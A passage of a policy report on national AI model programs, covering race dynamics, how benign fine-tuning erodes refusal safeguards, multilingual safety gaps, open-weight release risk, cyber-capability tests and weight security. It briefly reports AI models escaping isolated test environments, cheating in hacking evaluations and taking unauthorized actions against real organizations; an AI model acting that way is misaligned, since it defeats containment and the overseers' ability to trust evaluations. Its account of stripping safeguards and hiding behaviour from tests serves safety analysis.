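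When teams' capabilities are random, adding teams tends to narrow the capability gap between the top two. The table shows the model's probability of disaster when enmity is at its maximum of 1. A higher m means skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

| Teams | Chance of disaster, m = 1 | Chance of disaster, m = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 23% |
| 5 | 83% | 45% |
| 10 | 91% | 65% |

Extra teams don't always increase the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, m is 1, and enmity is below one-seventh, adding a third team to a race between two makes a disaster slightly less likely. The best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two, so it can be more cautious, and with so little enmity no team is desperate to win.

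Most national developers are too far behind to affect this race. When capabilities are public, a newcomer changes the leader's caution only if it becomes one of the top two. Adding more models like Apertus would not change the gap between those two.

The model is more relevant to programs that aim for the frontier, such as South Korea's $3.5 billion program. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, in *Access is Not Safety*, want mid-sized economies to pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive frontier models. They think such a partnership could put trustworthiness ahead of short-term competition, but accept that it would not do so by default.

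Under the budget formula, pooling money makes adequate safety work easier to afford, but under the race model it could also create a developer strong enough to make the leaders hurry. Dozens of weak developers would have too little money for safety but almost no influence on the race.

Developers far from the frontier can still race for smaller prizes. South Korea's contest eliminates teams after its evaluations, which gives each team a reason to postpone work that won't improve its score. The teams are competing for a subsidy, so the disaster in the race model isn't at stake, but they face a similar temptation to trade caution for speed.

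### Unsafe models from rich companies

Money does not guarantee safety. The Future of Life Institute graded companies in six areas, including current harms, which it assessed with nine indicators. The five American companies are all well funded, but their grades for current harms ranged from B- to F.

| Company | Grade for current harms |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- |
| OpenAI | C |
| Google DeepMind | C |
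| Meta | D- |
| xAI | F |

Meta is much richer than Z.ai, but Z.ai got a higher grade, a C-. The index leaves out small public developers such as the Apertus team, so its grades don't show how they would compare.

Companies with large safety budgets can also make basic mistakes. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had got out of supposedly isolated environments and into other organizations' systems. Woodward and Rogoyski treat OpenAI's case as a failure of containment. They say any organization can practice containment on its own infrastructure without owning a frontier model, so a small developer could do it well if it made the effort.

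These cases weaken the claim that fewer, richer developers would be safer. They don't show that small budgets are harmless, because even a careful developer needs experts to judge a model's knowledge of weapons. A gap in that testing probably matters little for a model as weak as Apertus. It would matter much more for a national model that came close to the frontier if its developer couldn't afford the tests.

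## What happens to safeguards when a foreign model is adapted

More than half of the national model projects that disclose their method build on another developer's open-weight model, most often Llama. These projects also start with the safety work that Meta, Google or Alibaba already did. If those safeguards survived adaptation, a small safety budget would matter much less, because a country would get most of its safeguards for free.

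### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text from a huge collection of documents. A pretrained model has no particular tendency to refuse harmful requests. The developer then trains it on examples of good answers, including refusals, and rewards it for the kinds of answers people prefer. Developers often publish the pretrained version as well as the finished one. A national team that starts from the pretrained version inherits no refusal training and has to do its own.

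Fine-tuning makes the answers in a new dataset more likely. For prompts x and answers y, it adjusts the weights to reduce

L = −average of log P(y | x),

where P(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. Suppose a team fine-tunes a model on 50,000 questions about Taiwanese tax law. None of the questions is harmful and none of the answers is a refusal, so L measures only how well the model answers tax questions. Training may change weights that refusals depend on, and L provides no pressure to change them back. The data also consists of 50,000 examples of doing what the user asks, which may make the model more compliant in general.

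*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that such training disrupts an internal mechanism that routes harmful requests to a refusal. This would explain why refusals are fragile and why developers can recover them.

### How much safety adaptation removes

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo before and after fine-tuning on harmless data. They collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibited, and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. After one pass through Alpaca, a public dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, the share of answers with the worst score rose from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama 2 and from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They followed Meta's recommended settings for Llama 2, so a conscientious developer could get the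 same result.

Those models are long out of date. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned newer models from four families, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on two popular conversation datasets. Across 235 fine-tuned versions, safety fell by an average of 2.58 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. Changes were larger for some types of request. The models became better at refusing to write malware but worse at refusing requests about fraud and child abuse. The researchers excluded 29 versions that had malfunctioned or could barely hold a conversation, so the result covers only adaptations that worked.

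The choice of base model affected safety far more than fine-tuning did on average. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 3 scored 94 for safety, while Mistral's model, which the company had released without safety training, scored 55. That 39-point gap is about 15 times the average loss from fine-tuning.

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, found larger losses in newer but smaller models. They prepared 1,000 harmless questions and answers in English, translated them into eight other languages, and fine-tuned six models on each version. Then they tested every model with 440 harmful requests. The table shows how often the smallest model in each family complied with the requests in English.

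| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning in English | In Portuguese | In Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

Qwen3's apparent improvement may indicate damage, because it also complied with fewer harmless requests. The models' scores on a general knowledge test did not reliably reveal any of these changes.

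Most national projects should expect smaller losses than Gemma's. The study's models with 3 to 4 billion parameters generally changed less than those with a billion or fewer, such as Gemma 3 1B. Hawkins and colleagues also chose strong training settings to bring out the risk. With gentler settings, Gemma 3 1B's rate after training in English rose to 44.1 percent instead of 65.5 percent.

Safety losses can add up when several organizations adapt a model in turn, as when a ministry fine-tunes a national model that a university has already fine-tuned from Llama. *SafeAnchor* (2026) reports that Llama 2's safety score fell from 91.4 to 78.3 after one round of ordinary training and to 24.9 after five rounds, which covered medicine, law, code, finance and science. A newer model might lose less safety, but a ministry can't assume that the original model's safety results still apply to its own version.

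### Harmful answers in other languages

Tests in English can fail to show that fine-tuning in another language has weakened a model's safeguards. After Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Training in languages other than English generally made this model more cautious in English, so a team that tested it only in English could have concluded that it had become safer.

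Some models are less safe in less common languages even before anyone adapts them. For *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) machine-translated 600 examples from English safety tests into seven Southeast Asian languages and had native speakers correct the translations. Llama 3.1 70B gave unsafe answers 9.1 percent of the time in English and 16.4 percent in the regional languages. Gemma 2 9B's rates were 4.1 and 8.2 percent. Stronger models had almost no gap. GPT-4.1's rates were 1.1 and 1.6 percent, and Gemma 3 27B was slightly safer in the regional languages.

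Questions that depend on local knowledge are harder to answer safely. Tasawong and colleagues also asked native speakers to write safe and unsafe requests about local customs, places and beliefs. GPT-4.1 answered these requests unsafely 13.3 percent of the time in English and 18.2 percent in the regional languages. Both rates are far above those for the translated questions, but the gap between English and the regional languages is uncertain because different automated judges scored the two sets of answers.

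Models aren't always less safe in less common languages. Hawkins and colleagues found that before fine-tuning, Gemma 3 1B complied with 30.2 percent of harmful requests in English but only 16.6 percent in Hindi. A small model may be too weak in Hindi to give a usable answer. If so, improving its Hindi could make it more dangerous as well as more useful.

Many developers add a filter, a separate model that checks requests or answers for harmful content. Filters also work less well in some languages. At the cutoff that Tasawong and colleagues used, OpenAI's moderation service caught none of the harmful requests translated into Burmese. Meta's Llama Guard 3 let through a request that Thai annotators considered harmful, which asked for a post insisting that Thailand's sky lantern festival doesn't disturb flights.

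Regional teams have begun to fill these gaps. *SEA-Guard* (2026) describes three filters trained on Southeast Asian cultural material. Too little suitable data existed, so the developers used language models to generate examples and label them as safe or harmful. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) uses the parts of a model that several languages share to extend refusals from major languages to less common ones. The adapted model refused harmful requests that the original had answered, and it rejected few harmless ones.

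Local teams also bring local politics into the definition of safety. Tasawong and colleagues told annotators to consider whether a text was appropriate under a country's traditions and regulations. The annotators disagreed about how to label criticism of Thailand's royal family, and they marked as unsafe a request for a blog post saying that it is acceptable to criticize Buddhism. Readers of a safety score from such a test need to know how much of it reflects dangerous advice and how much reflects taboos. A government could also use a filter that enforces such taboos to suppress dissent.

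### Singapore's SEA-LION before and after adaptation

Tasawong and colleagues tested the safety of three of Singapore's SEA-LION models, each alongside the base model it was adapted from. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers, with the base model's figure first and SEA-LION's second.

| Base model | Translated questions, English | Translated questions, regional languages | Local questions, regional languages | Average of all tests |
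|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1 → 3.7 | 16.4 → 5.8 | 29.1 → 19.1 | 17.1 → 8.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.1 → 5.9 | 8.2 → 9.9 | 27.9 → 18.7 | 14.3 → 11.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 → 4.7 | 4.8 → 5.7 | 15.3 → 16.2 | 9.8 → 10.8 |

The version built on Llama gave half as many unsafe answers as Llama itself. The version built on Gemma 2 became slightly less safe on the translated questions but much safer on local ones. Gemma 3 was the safest of the three base models, and adapting it made little difference overall. Three pairs are too few to establish a pattern, but a national team has less to improve when it starts with a strong base model.

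Tasawong and colleagues credit SEA-LION's training in the region's languages and cultures. They also tested models as filters, with and without an instruction to consider local norms. On requests in the regional languages about local taboos, the instruction raised the score of the newest SEA-LION model in their table by 7.3 points, but lowered Llama 3.3's by 2.7 and GPT-4o's by 1.5. The instruction seems to help only if the model has already learned the norms.

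There are two reasons to treat the SEA-LION results with caution. Some of the researchers work at AI Singapore, the state-funded program that develops the models. Gemma 3 27B, the automated judge for local questions in regional languages, was also one of the models tested.

By contrast, Thailand's Typhoon and Sweden's Nordic-Llama3, two national models built on Llama 3 8B, did worse than Llama on safety tests. In jailbreak tests by Chae and colleagues, attacks worked about twice as often on Typhoon as on Llama, and more than four times as often on Nordic-Llama3. Even without a jailbreak, Nordic-Llama3 gave harmful answers to five of ten questions, while Llama gave none. Chae and colleagues say both models continued Llama's pretraining, so their developers may have started from a version that hadn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. In that case, the starting model had few safeguards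 to lose, and the developers added too few of their own.

AI Singapore leaves much of the safety work to others. In the model card for *Gemma SEA LION v4 27B*, the developers warn that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and tell users to do their own safety fine-tuning. They give the same warning for *Qwen SEA LION v4.5 27B IT*, a later model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore's National Research Foundation funded both the later model and the safety benchmark, so the country has paid for a good test without making its developers responsible for fixing the problems it reveals. It isn't clear who else would be responsible. In 2023, Qi and colleagues doubted that the law would hold anyone liable if one party's fine-tuning removed another's safeguards.

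### What it costs to keep the safeguards

Adapting a foreign model can preserve, weaken or improve its safeguards, and the team adapting it has a lot of control over the outcome. The easiest precaution is to start from a model with good safety results, using the version that already refuses harmful requests.

The team can also mix safety examples into its training data, but this helps only partly. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca raised its rate of the most harmful answers from 5.5 percent to 31.8 percent. When Qi and colleagues added 250 safety examples to Alpaca, the rate rose to only 21.8 percent, and adding 1,000 did no better, at 22.1 percent.

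Limiting how far training can change the model has worked better. The five rounds of training that reduced Llama 2's safety score to 24.9 left it at 50.9 when safety data was mixed in, and at 81.6 with *SafeAnchor*'s own method, which constrains each update. *RefusalGuard* (2026) protects the internal structure behind refusals. When Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 were trained on school math problems, it preserved much more of their safety than ordinary fine-tuning did, and the models still did well at math. Both results come from developers testing their own methods. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of remedies on three tasks and three model families. DER, which replays stored examples during training and keeps the model's outputs on them close to the original ones, worked best.

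None of these methods requires a large company's budget. Taraghi and colleagues trained more than 260 versions of their models mainly on shared university processors, so a national team can try several settings and keep the safest useful result. Building safety into pretraining is a more durable remedy, but it is too expensive to repeat for every model. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) explores whether developers could do it once and transfer the result to other models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) instead offers a patch that a team can apply after fine-tuning without further training.

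A team has to retest the finished model whatever remedy it uses. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that harmless fine-tuning makes safety results less consistent, so one run of a test isn't enough. Retesting catches accidents better than sabotage, since Qi and colleagues showed that someone can deliberately hide harmful behavior from a standard test. They suggested that the licenses of open-weight models could require adapted versions to pass safety checks before release.

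Native speakers are probably the main expense. Tasawong and colleagues paid theirs $18 an hour. Suppose a team pays native speakers the same rate to correct the translations of 440 test requests, at five minutes each, and to read three answers to each request, at two minutes per answer. The work would take about 81 hours and cost roughly $1,450 per language. Even a project with $12,500 for safety could test eight languages, though fixing any problems it found would cost more.

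Developers can also add a filter inexpensively. In one test by Tasawong and colleagues, blocking harmful requests with Llama Guard raised Llama 3.1 70B's share of safe answers from 85.4 to 95.0 percent. It also reduced the share of requests that got a real answer from 81.5 to 61.6 percent, although some of the extra refusals were justified. But a filter protects only people who use the model through a service that runs one, and according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, 43 of the 50 national model projects have released their weights or plan to.

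## Whether national models spread dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability can leave a national AI program in four ways. The developer can publish a model's weights, or someone can steal them. Researchers can take what they learned to another employer or country. And a government can divert computers it bought for research to other uses, such as hacking.

Publishing model weights is by far the most common way national projects could spread dangerous capabilities. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* found that 43 of the 50 national model projects in the January 2026 index release their weights openly or have announced that they will.

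| What happens to the weights | Projects |
|---|---|
| Released under a permissive license | 26 |
| Released with restrictions, such as a ban on commercial use | 11 |
| Open release announced but not yet made | 6 |
| Kept closed | 3 |
| Unclear | 4 |

A developer cannot take back a model once it is published, and license restrictions on how people use their copies are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Llama was used for Chinese military purposes even though Meta's license prohibited this.

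The danger a release adds depends on what attackers could already download, because a criminal who can choose among free models has no reason to pick a weak one.

### Trained people and national computers

Skills are the hardest of the four routes to trace, though they have crossed borders. CNAS reports that the Chinese company 01.AI gave direct technical support to the builders of AlemLLM, Kazakhstan's national model. An engineer who worked on that project could now help build another. But a team mostly learns to build the kind of model it has built, so a mid-sized project mainly spreads the skills to build other mid-sized models.

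Computers are easier to count, and most new sovereign AI projects are data centers or computing schemes. A cluster that a government buys for its universities could also run a downloaded model for the government's hackers.

The best-documented AI-run hacking campaign used a commercial model hosted by its developer. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organizations, and it linked the group to the Chinese state. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. The attackers did not need a national model, but if they had run an open-weight model on a government cluster, no AI company would have been monitoring their use of it.

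Open-weight models are cheap to run. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reports that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A government could also rent processors abroad, so owning a cluster would give its hackers secrecy and a secure supply of computing power more than new abilities. Even so, a data center and a downloaded Chinese model would serve them better than a weak domestic model.

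### What national models add to the weights already public

Projects that adapt a foreign open-weight model start from weights that attackers already have. Fine-tuning a model on Taiwanese news doesn't teach it to break into computers. Fine-tuning may weaken the model's safeguards, but an attacker could have removed those from the original model.

National models trained from scratch could add more to the spread of dangerous capabilities, but most are small. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, has at least 40 times as many parameters as about two-thirds of them. Apertus 1.5 also did poorly in external tests of its hacking ability.

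South Korea's models come closest to an exception. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that all four companies then in the national contest openly released their newest models in July 2026. The best of them, Motif 3, has 314 billion parameters and scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The Korean news site mt.co.kr (2026) ranks another Upstage model, Solar Pro 4, second outside the United States and China, with a score of 42.

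Chinese open-weight models were still ahead of Motif 3. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and the closed model Claude Fable 5 scored 60. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that by September 1, the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader. The index changed slightly over the summer (Edaily gives the version behind Motif's score as 4.1.1, while the June scores come from 4.1), so small differences in score mean little. But an attacker who wanted a stronger model than Motif 3 could already download one.

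Motif 3, a model from a national program, scored only four points below GLM-5.2, which came out about a month earlier. CNAS judges that every from-scratch sovereign model lags far behind the frontier. That is true of most of them, but Motif 3 suggests the gap may not be permanent.

National models may add more danger where they have an advantage over other models. A model that writes the best Serbian could also write the most convincing scams in Serbian. One trained on a country's defense data could reveal information that no Chinese model could. These dangers are narrower than automated hacking, and comparing general benchmark scores would miss them.

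### The tests of Kimi K3

The clearest evidence of what models with public weights can do comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published that July. Two government testing bodies, Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot AI released its weights.

In the first test, ExploitBench, a model has to build a working attack from each of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets credit for partial progress, and the highest step is full code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target.

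The second test is a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The leading models' ExploitBench score comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
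| Full code execution, out of 41 tasks | | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed, out of 10 attempts | | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

Kimi K3 was a clear advance on the best previous open-weight model but was still far behind the closed ones. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it a way in. Even one success in ten attempts is enough to matter, because an attacker can try again. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks.

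Real networks are harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no defenders and didn't penalize the model for setting off alarms. The testers also switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, so an ordinary customer would get less help from them than the table suggests. Moonshot has released Kimi K3's weights under a custom license, TechInformed reports, and nobody can enforce such safeguards on a downloaded copy.

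These results are already out of date. In October, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of Kimi K3 that used much more computation in the later stages of training. The company removed cyber-related data from the training material. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without such precautions. Kimi K3.1 Pro still did better than Kimi K3.

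Moonshot published the weights of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on November 4. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses. Neither completed AISI's hardest network. In June, the US government had barred foreigners from using Mythos 5. Less than five months after Anthropic first released Mythos 5 to a few chosen partners, anyone could download a model that performed similarly on these tests.

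### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open-weight model is about three months behind closed models in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

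Earlier in the year, the research group Epoch AI (2026) put the average gap at four months on its index of general ability. The true gap is probably somewhat longer, because closed developers may have reached these scores privately before releasing a model.

The gap in hacking ability is wider. AISI estimated it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index was GLM-5.3. AISI's December tests suggest the gap has broadly held, although both open and closed models have become much more capable.

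This gap gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can run similar models without safeguards. Chinese companies currently determine how long the gap lasts. A national model would shorten it only if it were better than theirs.

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other dangers from its hacking tests. A model could be months behind the frontier at hacking but closer to it in biology, or the reverse.

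### When one release is enough

A dangerous model's weights need to become public only once. Suppose n developers each have a model that would be dangerous to publish, and each has a probability p of publishing it. If they decide independently, they all hold back with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one publishes is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Developers (n) | Chance of at least one release, p = 2% |
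|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 50 | 64% |

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the underlying problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider a group of well-meaning people, any of whom can take some action alone. Each estimates the action's value with some error. If the action is harmful, it happens whenever the most optimistic person's error is big enough to make it look good. A larger group is likely to include a more extreme optimist, so the action becomes more likely even though nobody has become more reckless.

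The value of p may depend on how large the harm is compared with a typical error in judging it (one standard deviation). If the errors follow a bell curve, p is 2 percent when the harm is about twice the typical error and 16 percent when the two are equal. At 16 percent, five developers have a 58 percent chance of at least one release. Adding developers is therefore most dangerous when the harm is hard to judge.

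Özcan and colleagues describe the same weakness in AI. The industry has no common standard, so one company can publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. Meta held back the weights of Muse Spark, which had crossed the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological capabilities before mitigation. Months later, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which beat Meta's newer Muse Wonder on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Those scores don't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is equally capable in chemistry or biology, but Meta's caution did not prevent the public from getting models of that general level.

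### Which developers belong in the formula

A developer counts toward n only if attackers could use its model to do serious harm, and could do so more effectively than with models they can already download. The 50 model projects CNAS listed therefore don't justify setting n at 50. Apertus meets neither condition, so publishing it adds nothing to P, and publishing 40 more models like it wouldn't either.

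If n developers are already above this threshold and each independently has probability p of publishing, a new one raises the chance that at least one publishes by p(1 − p)^n. Suppose there are eight such companies, mostly in China, and p is 2 percent. The chance that at least one of them publishes is then 14.9 percent. Adding a Korean developer above the threshold would raise it to 16.6 percent. Adding twenty developers below the threshold instead would leave it at 14.9 percent.

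However, 2 percent could be far too low for a national program, because 86 percent of these projects release their models openly or plan to. If even one national developer crossed the threshold and kept to that policy, a release would be very likely. How the developer's government viewed openness would then matter far more than the number of other developers.

Developers also decide repeatedly whether to release a model. Five developers that each finish four dangerous models a year make 20 such decisions, which gives a 33 percent chance of at least one release in any given year.

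Developers base these decisions partly on what other developers do. Moonshot said it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Under that rule, Moonshot can publish more capable models as its competitors build them. Once one developer has published a dangerous model, the others have less reason to withhold their own, since releasing them would add less risk.

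Governments can push many developers in the same direction at once. On October 16, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying such models abroad but not using them over the internet. If China applied such rules strictly, most of the leading open-weight developers would have to hold back their models at the same time.

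Shared influences like these can change P considerably. Suppose that in one year out of ten the mood is permissive and each developer has a 20 percent chance of publishing, while in the other nine years nobody publishes. Each developer's average chance is still 2 percent a year, but with 20 developers the chance of at least one release is about 10 percent, compared with 33 percent if they decided independently. But in a permissive year, about four of them would publish.

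Competition can have the opposite effect. A developer struggling to attract users may publish its weights to win them, and when there are more developers, more of them struggle. In that case p rises with n, and the formula understates the risk.

### What would put more national developers above the threshold

One way national models could spread dangerous capabilities is that capable models now take less computation to train. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train in 2023 and scores 126 for general ability. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24, roughly a quarter as many, and scores 148.

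SK Telecom's training run for A.X K1 was probably not much smaller than Moonshot's. If each of its 1,024 to 1,536 processors did 400 trillion useful operations a second for 73 days, the total was between 2.6 × 10^24 and 3.9 × 10^24 operations. A well-funded national project can already afford this much computation. Skill, data and the later stages of training probably explain much of the remaining difference between Korean and Chinese models.

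Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of reaching the frontier grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. So more national developers may become able to build a model that would have seemed dangerous in 2025, while few can build one that beats the best public weights. As long as someone else keeps publishing better models, the falling cost of matching older ones won't by itself add many national developers to n.

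Projects that aim directly at the frontier are more likely to spread dangerous capabilities. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* lists from-scratch projects of this kind in Japan, India, Germany and South Korea. South Korea's $3.5 billion program is the most serious candidate, and a frontier model pooled among several countries would be another. Such a project would add only one or two developers, but their decisions about publishing would matter.

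If foreign developers stopped releasing open models, more countries could be pushed to train their own, and the best public weights would stop improving. A national developer whose model was nine months behind the best open-weight one, and kept improving at the same rate, would catch up about nine months after the foreign releases stopped. Its next release would then give attackers capabilities they couldn't get from existing public models.

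Developers were still releasing open models in late 2026. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that in October, a social media account linked to Chinese state media announced that two leading developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, were now registered to publish models openly and license them abroad. Amazon published Ergo's weights on December 1. Mozilla reports that Washington had debated a ban over the summer and decided against it. But China's draft controls would let its government cut off the largest source of open models, and a single decision in Beijing could change how much national models matter.

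### Keeping weights from thieves

Theft matters only for weights that a developer keeps private. It is a minor worry for most national projects because anyone can already download their models, as with Apertus.

The usual scale for the rest comes from RAND, an American research organization. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, sets out five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should stop.

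| Level | Attacker | Approximate budget for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker working alone for a few weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | $1 billion |

RAND advised developers to keep all copies of their weights on a few controlled systems and to limit how many people can access them. That is difficult for a consortium of universities that trains its model on a shared public supercomputer. The weights are also easy to carry. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

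Small developers would struggle to reach the higher security levels. A level 4 attacker could spend more on stealing a model than Taiwan spent on the TAIDE project. No state would pay that much for a model like TAIDE, so low security is a reasonable choice for a weak model. It becomes a bad choice if the model improves without an increase in the security budget.

AI is also making attackers with small budgets stronger. At AISI's figure of $46 per long attack with GLM-5.2, an amateur with $1,000 could pay for more than 20 attempts. Defenses that were good enough for level 1 or 2 in 2024 may no longer be good enough.

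A developer that publishes its weights may still have a more dangerous unpublished version to protect. Moonshot's comparison version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lacked the precautions, was better at hacking than the published version, so a thief would gain more from it than from the public download. The same would apply to a national developer that removed dangerous knowledge before release but kept the original model on its servers.

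The most valuable model weights in a national data center could belong to a foreign company. If a government persuades the company to run its best closed model on local servers, so that nobody abroad can cut off access, a copy of the model has to be stored there. The government's security agency could help protect that copy, which is help few private startups can count on. But if the data center only met security level 2 or 3, a rival state could steal a frontier model from it, even if the host country had never trained one.

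## How many models independent evaluators can test

Developers need to know what a model can do before deciding whether to publish its weights, and governments need to know before deciding how closely to guard them. Developers test their own models, but they have a stake in the results, and outside testers are scarce. If national programs add models faster than governments add testers, outside testers will evaluate a smaller share of the models in use.

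### What an outside evaluation takes

A tester first needs access to the model, which for a closed model depends on the developer's goodwill. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that outside testers often share one connection with a cap on use, and that some now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. "You have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organization METR, said of developers.

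National models are much easier to obtain because testers can download most of them, and they can then study them for as long as they like. But testers who start after a model is published can't prevent a dangerous release.

Designing a good test takes a long time. The American company Scale AI and the US government's AI testing center announced a partnership in February 2025 and published their first test, DualChem, in October 2026. It has 600 questions about chemistry work that has both harmless and harmful uses. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale keeps the questions private because a model trained on them could score well without having the ability they test. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale has already run DualChem on about 30 models, so it could probably add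 a few models from national programs with little extra work.

Hacking tests can be more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a test in which models exploit serious software flaws that nobody has made public. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for it. At those prices, 40 flaws would cost $2 million to $4 million, and a test built on them would lose much of its value once software makers fixed the flaws.

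The main running cost is expert labor. IFP, an American think tank, estimated in May 2026 that one technical employee at the US center costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. These employees try different tools and instructions to bring out a model's full ability. Then they read hundreds of pages of the model's working to check whether it solved a problem, guessed or was given a faulty question. This reading matters more now that models cheat. Britain's AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

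In IFP's budget, computing power costs only 8 percent as much as staff and overhead. However, AISI found that agents score higher when testers let them use more computing power, so a tester who can't afford long runs may underestimate a model's ability.

Testers also need somewhere safe to run a strong model. In 2026, agents in an AISI hacking test took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports nineteen such events across ten test runs. AISI has since tightened its testing environment's security, and a new institute would need similar protection before testing a model that strong.

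### The main public testers

The British and American testers' budgets are public. Comparable figures for the other testers are hard to find, so their part in joint exercises is a better guide to what they do.

| Tester | Yearly budget | Known testing work |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | About $80 million | More than 30 frontier systems in two years |
| United States | $10 million | Joint tests with Britain, including OpenAI's o1 and Kimi K3 |
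| Japan | | Co-led joint exercises on languages and on agents |
| Singapore | | Co-led the same two exercises |
| South Korea | | Took part in the exercise on languages |
| European Union | | Helped run the hacking tests in the exercise on agents |
| India | | Outside the international network as of December 2025 |

The figure of 30 systems comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers the two years to late 2025. AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. Its published work names models from American companies and from China's Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. No title or summary in its list of publications up to late October 2026 names a model from a national program. AISI may have tested some without saying so, but it gives priority to other models.

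AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model. In September 2026, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI regained access after 17 days.

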